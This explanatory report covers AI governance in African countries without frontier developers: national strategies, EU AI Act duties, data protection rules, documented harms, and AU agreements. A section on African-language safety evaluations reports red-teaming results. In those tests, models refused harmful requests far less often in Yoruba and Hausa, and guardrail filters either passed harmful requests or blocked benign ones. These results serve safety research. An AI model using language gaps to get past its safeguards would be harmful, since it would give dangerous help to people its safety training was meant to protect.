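# AI governance in Africa and other countries without frontier AI developers

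## What does governing AI mean in a country that does not build frontier models?

AI governance covers the laws, public bodies and official plans a state uses to try to steer how people build and use AI. The most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, come from a small number of companies called frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A non-frontier jurisdiction is a country or bloc where no frontier developer is based and people mostly use models built elsewhere. Most countries are non-frontier jurisdictions, including South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and every other member of the African Union (AU), the intergovernmental body of the continent's 55 states.

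California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a numerical threshold for frontier AI. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need about eight years to perform that many operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

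A country without frontier developers can still build or run its own AI. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) separately measures frontier model building, the infrastructure to run AI at scale, and AI use, and a country can do well on one while hardly featuring on another. *AI governance in Africa*, a case study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, gives two examples of countries building their own models. It drew on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries. Egypt has built Karnak, an Arabic language model that already processes government documents, and Nigeria is developing Atlas, which covers the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. Neither model makes its country a frontier jurisdiction, but a government that runs its own model has to supervise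 itself as well as foreign suppliers.

Large data centres also make the distinction between countries that build frontier models and those that don't less clear, because the host state controls land, power and permits even when the models' owner is abroad. A large market has a similar effect. Microsoft estimates that 17.6% of working-age people in India use AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States, but India has more users because its population is about four times as large.

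A government without a frontier developer in its country mostly governs how AI is used. Kenya, for example, can make rules for a Nairobi bank that buys software built on a frontier model and uses it to decide who gets a loan, but it cannot easily inspect the model's training in California. In AI law, the company that builds or sells the software is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

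### Strategies, policies and statutes

Official documents on AI differ widely in legal weight. A strategy, such as Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030, sets goals. A policy, such as Rwanda's National AI Policy, sets the government's approach. Only a statute, such as South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, creates duties that courts enforce. A bill is a proposed statute and binds nobody until it becomes law. In 2026, Kenya had a strategy launched in March 2025, a policy that the ICT ministry was still drafting, and a bill before the Senate, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*.

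The OECD's table of national AI strategies in Africa reflects information available in April 2026.

| OECD's grouping | Country and year of adoption |
|---|---|
| Early movers | Mauritius (2018, update planned for 2026), Egypt (2020, updated 2025), Rwanda (2022), Tunisia (2022) |
| Recent adopters | Benin, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe (2023); Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia (2024); Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria (2025); Zimbabwe (2026) |
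| Policy framework, with a strategy under development | South Africa (2024), Lesotho (2025), Togo, Uganda |

Some of these entries are questionable. Zimbabwe appears twice, under 2023 and 2026, but the OECD's reference list contains only the 2026 document. Lesotho is listed both as having adopted a strategy and as still working on one; the document cited for it is a policy with an implementation plan. Côte d'Ivoire's strategy is dated 2025 in the table and 2024 in the references. The file cited for Mauritania has "Draft April-2024" in its name, so the government may not have adopted it. The table lists strategies, but Rwanda's entry is a policy in the sense used here. Kenya's date matches the one Citizen Digital gives.

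Of the 55 AU members, 17 have adopted an AI strategy, or 16 without Lesotho, counting each country once. This count is a poor guide to binding rules, because a country can adopt a strategy without having an AI statute, and some protections can come from a strong privacy statute even where there is no strategy.

### The EU AI Act

Governments drafting AI statutes can use the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as a model, though whether it suits African institutions is a separate question. The Act is a risk-tier framework, which sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and places heavier duties on the higher tiers. Kenya's 2026 bill also singles out high-risk systems. Lawyers call a rule copied from one legal system into another a legal transplant. The wider spread of EU rules, whether governments copy them or companies apply them worldwide, is known as the Brussels effect.

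The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four tiers. At the top are nine practices that the Act bans outright:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
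- biometric categorisation to infer certain protected characteristics
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent

The second tier is for high-risk systems. A system can fall into it because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, border control or the courts, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy (Annex I). The next tier down is for systems with a transparency duty. Providers of chatbots have to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI have to make its output identifiable as AI-generated. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the Act adds no rules for them. In the Commission's view, these are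 the vast majority of systems in use.

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, outside the tiers, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model. These providers must meet transparency and copyright rules, including publishing a summary of their training data. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it may pose systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce those risks. This is the part of the Act that applies directly to frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand technical documentation from them, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines.

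For a company that wants to sell credit-scoring software in the EU, the high-risk tier involves a good deal of work. The duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* come down to roughly this sequence:

1. Build the system to the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, information for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and make it accessible to people with disabilities.
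2. Set up a quality management system for the company's own processes.
3. Put the system through a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the requirements, before selling it or putting it into use.
4. Draw up an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and add the company's name and contact address.
5. Register the system.
6. Keep the documentation and logs, correct faults, and prove conformity when an authority gives reasons for asking.

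The third step often involves no outside inspection. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before a July 2026 amendment, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including credit scoring and hiring. Biometric systems need assessment by an independent "notified body" unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure set by the product's own safety law. The amendment seems to have left this division unchanged, since its new list of categories for designating notified bodies covers regulated products and biometrics but not lending or recruitment. A substantially modified system must be assessed again.

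None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies and procedures for conformity assessment. The dates below come from the regulation, the Commission's account and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

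| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including the transparency tier |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content from systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
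| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Each member state must also have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, in which companies test products under supervision and adapted rules. A legislature that copies the high-risk chapter in 2026 would therefore adopt rules that no European regulator has yet enforced.

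### What data protection law already covers

Existing laws already apply to the bank in Nairobi. South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each have a data protection statute and a data protection authority, the public body that enforces it. These statutes apply to any AI system that handles information about an identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to use the data must have a lawful ground for using it, keep it accurate and secure, and give people access to the data held about them.

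The provisions closest to AI regulation concern automated decisions. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that have legal or substantial effects on a person and are based solely on automated profiling, for instance of creditworthiness or performance at work. It makes exceptions for contracts and for decisions governed by another law. A lender that uses the contract exception to reject an applicant must explain enough of the underlying logic for the applicant to respond, and must let them do so. Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires an organisation that makes an automated decision of this kind to notify the person in writing. The person can then ask for a new decision that is not based solely on automation. Nigeria's act of 2023 and Rwanda's law of 2021 contain similar rights.

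The right applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means. If a loan officer looks at the score and clicks "decline", the bank can argue that a human made the decision, and the right may no longer apply. These provisions also do not require the full set of checks that the EU Act demands before a high-risk system goes on sale. The applicant has to learn of the decision and object to it. Privacy law is also of little help when a system does harm without processing personal data, as when a chatbot gives a farmer bad advice about pesticides.

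Consumer protection, cybersecurity and sector laws fill some of these gaps. The OECD argues that strengthening such laws is often more feasible than passing a comprehensive AI statute. Under this multi-regulator model, existing regulators keep their mandates and learn to oversee AI in their own fields. The model depends on regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, skill, legal power and independence needed to enforce the law. The OECD found that technical capacity was limited in most African countries.

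### How many people use AI, and on whose computers

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 23.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in South Africa used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya, 7.2% in Rwanda and 17.8% worldwide. The share had risen in all four countries since the first half of 2025, by nearly four percentage points in South Africa and by less than one in Kenya. The worldwide share reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to a September 2026 report on Microsoft's update by the Thai news site RYT9.

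The Nigerian number is probably a regional average rather than a measurement of Nigeria, since eleven other West African countries, from Ghana to Niger, have exactly the same value in all three periods. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft assigns the regional average to countries for which it lacks data. The Kenyan press often compares Kenya with its neighbours, but that comparison has the same problem, because Uganda, Tanzania, Ethiopia and five others all have the same figure, 7.6%.

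Microsoft's figure for Kenya is also disputed. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares it with a survey in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya reported using an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. The survey covers only people who are online, while Microsoft counts everyone of working age, but this difference cannot explain the whole gap. If it did, fewer than one in ten Kenyan adults would be online, and the real share is several times higher. Online surveys also tend to attract keen internet users. Microsoft estimates national use from activity on its own platforms, which is less reliable in a country where most people go online by phone. The true figure very likely lies between the two, but nobody has established it.

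Access explains much of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. In what Microsoft calls the Global South, 65.7% of people use the internet and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 90.1% and 70.1% in the Global North. The overall rates of AI use are 15.4% in the South and 27.5% in the North, but relative to the number of people with basic digital skills, they are about 32% and 39%, a much narrower gap.

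Figures on computing capacity are scarcer. Officials at the Nairobi workshop named the shortage of advanced computing among their most persistent constraints, and the OECD says a concentrated chip market and geopolitics make the hardware hard to get even for those who can pay. The OECD's partial list of national infrastructure projects includes a supercomputer in Senegal, data centre expansion in Egypt and a cloud partnership between Tunisia and the Chinese company Huawei, but nothing from South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda. Citizen Digital reports that Kenya's national strategy needs at least 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure for AI.

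## What is at stake for people in these countries?

People in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda encounter AI as bank customers, patients, voters and users of public services, often through systems built or trained elsewhere. Some of the harms are documented. For example, scammers have cloned a Nigerian influencer's voice, and tests show that many models perform worse in African languages than in English. Other harms, such as misdiagnosis by medical AI, are still mostly predictions. The work behind AI and online platforms can also harm the people who do it, as content moderators in Kenya have argued in lawsuits over their working conditions.

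### Loans and frozen accounts

A credit-scoring model uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. If most of those borrowers had salaries, the model has little data for judging a market trader with an uneven income. *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (Adetokunbo Abiola, allAfrica, 2026) describes this problem in Nigerian micro-lending. Most of the training data comes from salaried Android users in Lagos, so the software classes a trader with a cheap phone and a habit of changing SIM cards as high risk, and the lender rejects her instantly. The lender is unlikely to discover the mistake, because a rejected applicant can't show that she would have repaid the loan. A Nigerian company could make the same error with its own model if its data came mainly from Lagos office workers.

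Errors in fraud detection can hurt people quickly. Abiola describes Angela Olusola, a 46-year-old mother of three whose account was frozen for two to three days because an AI system mistook a run of transactions for fraud. She had no savings, so she couldn't buy food, pay for transport or restock her business. But banks adopted these systems because fraud was rising sharply, and switching them off would hurt customers too.

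Abiola gives no source for Olusola's case or for the make-up of the training data. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission provides better evidence. Its 2024 annual report, quoted in Glory Chidera Madueke's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (allAfrica, 2026), found that many organisations disregard the requirement to involve a real human in decisions, a practice "quite notorious in credit scoring". The commission also had "a strong suspicion" that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason. To measure the harm, someone would have to use the lenders' data to compare the model's error rates for informal traders and salaried workers.

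### Cloned voices in scams and elections

A scammer needs only some recordings of a voice to clone it, and public figures have plenty online. In 2025, according to Abiola, scammers took a real video of Martins Vincent Otse, a popular Nigerian influencer, and added AI-generated speech in his voice. They spread the fake version on Facebook, where Otse appeared to recommend an online chat scheme that supposedly paid up to $1,000 a month. The scheme's real purpose was to collect people's personal information and savings. It is unclear how many people lost money.

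Before Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, an audio clip went viral in which the candidate Atiku Abubakar and other members of his party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers judged it false and AI-generated. Investigations followed, but nobody was prosecuted. Abiola blames a gap in the law, which doesn't say who is responsible when a generative model produces false content. This is only partly convincing, since a fabricated recording can defame someone whatever tool produced it, and finding the person who made it may be the harder problem. The clip's effect on the election result is not documented.

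Techarena (2026), drawing on the security company ESET, reports that criminals in Kenya already use AI to write phishing messages, build fake websites and imitate people's voices and faces. ESET sells protection against such attacks, so it has an incentive to overstate the threat.

### Cyberattacks on weak systems

AI tools can help attackers find weaknesses and write messages that deceive staff, but the damage also depends on the target's defences. An office that installs security updates late leaves known flaws open for longer, and AI shortens the time an attacker needs to exploit them. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that John Tanui, the senior official in Kenya's ICT ministry, said in November 2026 that cyber defences were uneven and that many organisations lacked the money and skills to run their own security operations centre. He was speaking at the launch of SecureKE, a shared centre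 meant to monitor systems and respond to attacks for public bodies and private companies.

A parliamentary report of November 2025 listed the Judiciary, the public prosecutor's office, the Kenya Ports Authority and the National Drought Management Authority among the targets of cybercrime. The incidents included data breaches and leaks of personal information. They are evidence of weak defences, but allAfrica's account does not link them to AI, so AI-assisted attacks on these institutions remain a prediction.

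Kenya's official counts of cyber threats don't show how many involved AI, and most of the events counted are probably automated probes that fail. The national response centre recorded about 4.56 billion "cyber threat events" in the last three months of 2025, and Capital FM's *Cyber threats in Kenya up 29pc to 11.1bn* (2026) gives a later and larger total. Successful attacks often go unreported. An expert quoted by Techarena said that many Kenyan organisations deal quietly with ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The Communications Authority, which regulates the sector, has blamed poor patching, low awareness and criminals' growing use of AI. Better patching would help against attacks whether or not they use AI.

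The Kenyan government has started to respond. In July 2026 Raymond Omollo, the principal secretary for the interior, said that the government wanted to amend the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 because AI had exposed gaps in it (Nyamu, 2026, *Gov't seeks tougher cyber laws to combat AI-enabled threats*). He also welcomed Parliament's approval of a National Cybersecurity Agency (Citizen Digital, *Gov't steps up cybersecurity, AI governance amid rising digital threats*). A government technical committee has also proposed a national framework for defending against AI-enabled threats, including deepfakes (Whitehead, 4 December 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*).

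### How models behave in African languages

Most AI safety research is in English, and a model that learns to refuse harmful requests in English may not refuse them in other languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with about 2,000 requests in each language, roughly half of them kept for testing. An AI model wrote scenarios set in countries where each language is spoken, then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the requests as safe or unsafe. The requests were then machine-translated from English, and reviewers corrected the translations. Because each request exists in both English and the African language, a difference in scores between the two reflects the language and not the subject.

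Another AI model judged the answers. These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
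| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is about two points for the best model and 44 for the worst. In all four models, language quality falls more than safety does. The open models, which anyone can download and run, do worse than the two commercial ones. This matters for African developers who choose open models to save money. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as the top-scoring model and may favour that model's style. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the judgements.

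Many developers also put a separate filter, called a guardrail model, in front of the main model to catch harmful requests. Nearly half of the guardrail models that Azime and colleagues tested scored 53.1% or lower at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. About half the requests were harmful, so random guessing would score roughly 50%. Some filters mostly let harmful requests through, while others blocked too many harmless ones, which could leave a Hausa speaker's ordinary health question unanswered.

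Refusal rates can be a misleading measure of safety in African languages. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but an AI judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. The paper reports that the model often failed to engage with the Hausa text at all and was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which tested Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, found that several older models refused far less often in Yoruba than in English. For one of them, the refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower. Poor comprehension probably explains much of these seemingly opposite results, because one scoring method can count a muddled reply as a refusal while another counts it as a failure to refuse.

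The documented harm is therefore mainly that people who write in these languages get worse answers. There is also a predicted harm. A model that can barely write Hausa can't give much dangerous help in it, but this protection will weaken as its Hausa improves, unless its safety training improves too. Language skill and safety can go together, since one model in the Yoruba and Pidgin tests understood the requests well and still gave few harmful answers.

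Improvements can be inexpensive. Azime and colleagues trained small guardrail models that performed about as well as models up to 30 times their size. They also trained another small model on examples of good responses, which raised its score at telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. Such work needs text and speech from native speakers. Abiola objects that local data-collection hubs sign release forms under which ordinary Nigerians lose ownership of their recorded voices, which a company could then use for voice cloning. Abiola gives no case where this has happened.

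Governments now have a direct stake in the quality of these models. According to Madueke, Nigeria launched GovGuide in May 2026, an assistant developed with Meta to help people use government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Azime and colleagues didn't test GovGuide, so their scores don't show how well it works. Still, a wrong answer from such a service could lead someone to miss out on a benefit or make a wasted journey.

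### Medical tools and the cost of delay

Regulators normally check products classified as medical devices before they go on sale. South Africa's Medicines and Related Substances Act classifies a product by the purpose its developer declares, so an app that checks symptoms or monitors heart rate can avoid this review if the developer markets it as a wellness product. Abiola reports, without naming them, that some diagnostic tools in Nigeria were registered as wellness apps and not as medical devices with NAFDAC, the food and drug regulator.

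Claims about how this affects patients are largely predictions. *The ethics and law of medical AI in South Africa* considers skin cancer detection software that performs worse on dark skin. It applies that gap to a Cape Town clinic where over 40% of patients have one of the two darkest skin types on a standard scale, and projects that the software could classify up to one in three melanomas as harmless. Clinicians have described near-misses, but formal audits in South African hospitals are scarce. For language models in health care, Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026) likewise describes large-scale, peer-reviewed evidence of widespread harm as "still emerging".

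The numbers are firmer for software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB). It scores each X-ray, and people who score above a chosen threshold get a further test. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* reports a meta-analysis of five African studies in which the software identified 87% of people with TB and correctly cleared 74% of those without it. If a team screened 1,000 people, 20 of whom had TB, the software would at those rates find about 17 of the 20, miss three and send around 255 people without TB for a test they didn't need. That may still be a large improvement for a team with nobody to read X-rays.

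All five studies had a high risk of bias, and the meta-analysis couldn't assess the effect of HIV, which is common in southern Africa and can change how TB looks on an X-ray. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, but only conditionally, because the certainty of the evidence is low. A threshold set for one population can also be wrong for another, and *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* lists preset thresholds among the problems health programmes in poorer countries have faced.

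Accurate tools also don't necessarily improve health, and the review found little evidence on outcomes for patients or health services. It describes a malaria tool that analyzes smartphone photographs of blood smears and was 98.4% accurate in a clinical validation, comparable to human microscopists. But the original report on the tool doesn't describe any testing in African health facilities.

Waiting for better evidence can also harm patients. Nigeria has about 510,000 new TB cases a year, 61,000 of them in children, according to WHO's *Nigeria intensifies tuberculosis response*. *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB*, a study of AI-read portable X-rays in Nigeria, estimates that the health system misses over 200,000 cases. It attributes most of them to underdiagnosis, because screening and diagnostic tools are scarce and underused. If a regulator delayed this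 software for a year to require a local trial, some of these people would go undiagnosed that year. The number would depend on the supply of X-ray machines, laboratory tests and drugs, since the software only helps to decide who needs a test.

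## What has the African Union agreed, and does it bind anyone?

The African Union's main agreement on AI is a strategy that places no enforceable duty on any member state. The AU's Executive Council, where all 55 members are represented, adopted it in July 2024. An older AU treaty on cybersecurity and data protection binds the states that have ratified it, but only 16 had done so by July 2024. In April 2025, the AU and 52 African governments signed a declaration in Kigali, Rwanda, that promised a $60 billion AI fund and backed a new Africa AI Council.

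### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) runs from 2025 to 2030. Its summary lists five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as computing and skills, cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth. Most of the strategy's fifteen action areas concern development, such as using AI in farming, health care and schools, or supporting start-ups.

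The AU advises governments to start by putting the laws they already have fully into effect, including those on data protection, consumer protection, cybersecurity and competition. It calls this "a crucial first step". It then advises them to look for gaps, such as in protection for gig workers, standards for the AI that public bodies buy, and approval of AI as a medical device. Such approval would help with diagnostic tools that reach patients as "wellness apps". The AU also favours risk-based regulation, names the EU AI Act among the foreign examples to consider, and proposes model legislation that each country could adapt.

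Some of the institutions it recommends are quite ambitious:

- independent national bodies that oversee AI, enforce standards and give people redress
- public registers of the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain
- regulatory sandboxes
- a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop large AI systems likely to affect African societies significantly

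Of the proposals, the ethics board comes closest to covering frontier developers, but a company training a model in California would have no legal duty to apply to the board.

The chapter on safety treats the subject largely as information security. It describes safe systems as those that block intruders and protect data, and whose operators find and contain breaches quickly. The AU takes its list of threats from a British government paper: digital crime such as fraud and cyberattacks, damage to politics from synthetic media, and physical danger as AI is built into infrastructure and weapons. It adds a military scenario in which AI systems wrongly predict a conflict and each side raises its readiness in response to the other. The chapter doesn't cover models that act against their operators' instructions, although elsewhere the AU says it wants its Commission, the Union's secretariat, to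 lead African participation in debates on "existential risks". The chapter's proposals include a centre of excellence on AI safety, an annual conference, an expert group on peace and security, and better national cyber defences.

The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for setting up governance frameworks, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028. As the first phase ends, the clearest progress is in national strategies. The AU counted six countries with a national strategy in 2024, and the OECD's table lists six more adoptions in 2025 or 2026. These adoptions can't all be credited to the continental strategy, because the AU's annex already described Kenya and Nigeria as working on AI policies.

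The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, has a five-member AI advisory group with a mandate from 2024 to 2028, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The council held a ministerial meeting on AI on 16 April 2026 and adopted a communiqué, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*. Earlier that year, the AU Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, appointed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health, according to Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency. The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has also produced a plan for the same period, the *AI Roadmap for Africa*. It is unclear whether the ethics board, the centre of excellence or the annual conference exists yet.

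None of this gives a citizen grounds to sue. A Kenyan judge can't order the government to create an AI oversight body because the AU recommended one. The strategy has no ratification procedure, no deadline for any particular country and no penalty, and member states evaluate their own progress. The AU says member states have "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, call it a "guiding light" for countries writing their own rules, which is a fair description.

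The AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, allows the Assembly to impose sanctions on a member that fails to comply with the Union's decisions and policies. Using that power to enforce the AI strategy would be difficult, because a government told to "promote" or "support" something can claim to have complied by doing very little. According to the OECD, the strategy also calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI, which could be firmer. Its force would depend on whether it is a treaty, like the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, or a statement of principles.

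### The Malabo Convention

A treaty binds states that formally consent to it by ratifying it. The AU Assembly adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. States that join must set up a data protection authority, criminalize certain cyber activities and help one another with investigations, according to Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, described the convention as the only one in the world to combine cybersecurity, cybercrime, electronic transactions and data protection.

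The convention needed 15 ratifications to take effect, and collecting them took almost nine years. According to the South African law firm Michalsons, Mauritania deposited the fifteenth with the AU on 9 May 2023, and the convention came into force 30 days later, on 8 June. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa’s Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* noted that Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not ratified it. None of them had done so by 8 July 2024, when a status list from the African Union (2024) showed only São Tomé and Príncipe added to the original 15.

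| Country | Signed the convention | Ratified it (by 8 July 2024) | Own data protection statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | February 2023 | No | 2013 |
| Kenya | No | No | 2019 |
| Nigeria | January 2024 | No | 2023 |
| Rwanda | April 2019 | November 2019 | 2021 |

Signing shows an intention to join, but the convention's duties begin with ratification. On the July 2024 list, Rwanda and Ghana had both ratified, so a Rwandan investigator tracing a scam run from Accra could use the treaty to ask for help. A Kenyan investigator could not, because Kenya had not ratified. For a bank customer in Nairobi or Lagos, the national statute matters far more, because the local authority and courts apply it.

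The convention is also old, drafted in 2011, over a decade before chatbots became common. *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* (Diallo, 2024) treats implementation and updating as the remaining challenges.

### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

African ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 4 April 2025, at the end of a summit in Kigali. The text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists every AU member except the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed.

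The declaration uses stronger language than the strategy. The signatories say they "shall" develop AI courses, build regional data centres, create shared African datasets and prefer African suppliers when they buy AI. They also support national AI policies that follow the continental strategy, and a platform for sharing advice on regulation. But the declaration has no ratification procedure, no enforcement body and hardly any deadlines. A government could therefore buy all its AI from American companies without breaking any law, although it would be breaking a political promise.

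The largest promise is the Africa AI Fund, which would combine $60 billion of public, private and philanthropic money to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. The declaration doesn't name a contributor, a manager or a start date. $60 billion is about 50 times the minimum cost of Kenya's AI strategy, and about nine months of Africa's infrastructure investment, which the Institute for Security Studies puts at $80 billion a year.

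In April 2025, ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* described the fund as still to come, and no government or donor appears to have publicly committed money to it by late 2026. Two later schemes should not count towards the $60 billion. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February 2026 and met in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion fund in November to anchor a wider $50 billion effort.

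### What the Africa AI Council has done

The council belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, companies and development partners that promotes digital technology, and not to the AU. However, the AU Commission co-chairs the Smart Africa committee that the declaration put in charge of the council. Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, formally established the council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

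Seven of the fifteen members of Smart Africa's AI council are ICT ministers. The other eight are independent members, chosen after more than 400 people applied, Tech and Biz reports. The Herald's *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council* names Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa, Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa, and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, among the members. Google and Microsoft bring knowledge that few ministries have, but they also have a commercial interest in the council's advice on procurement and regulation.

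The council first met on 24 January 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026). It first met in person in Barcelona, alongside a mobile industry trade fair. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on "coordinated policy approaches", training and partnerships, but no specific decision.

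By December the council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" to help them. Officials, researchers and companies will work on one narrow question at a time and compare what has worked elsewhere. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no dates for this work and no method for choosing participants. After a year, the council's visible output is meetings and an organisation, and it has no power to make rules for governments or companies.

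### What coordination could add

The best argument for working together is that expertise is scarce. People speak Hausa in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana, so one good safety test in Hausa could serve regulators in all three. The OECD recommends sharing computing capacity, benchmarks and technical standards for similar reasons. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) expect the harms of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe on the continent, and want the council to convene a temporary working group on AI safety. None of the six groups has safety in its name, though the governance group could take on the subject.

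Common rules would also help companies that sell across borders. The Kigali signatories promised to use the African Continental Free Trade Area for this, including through a shared regulatory sandbox, where a Ghanaian health start-up might test its product under supervision once instead of separately in each country. The AU Assembly adopted the free trade area's Protocol on Digital Trade in February 2024, but like the Malabo Convention, it depends on ratification. An undated MEA Tech Watch report, *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market*, describes the AU Commission's work on common data rules for a single digital market by 2030.

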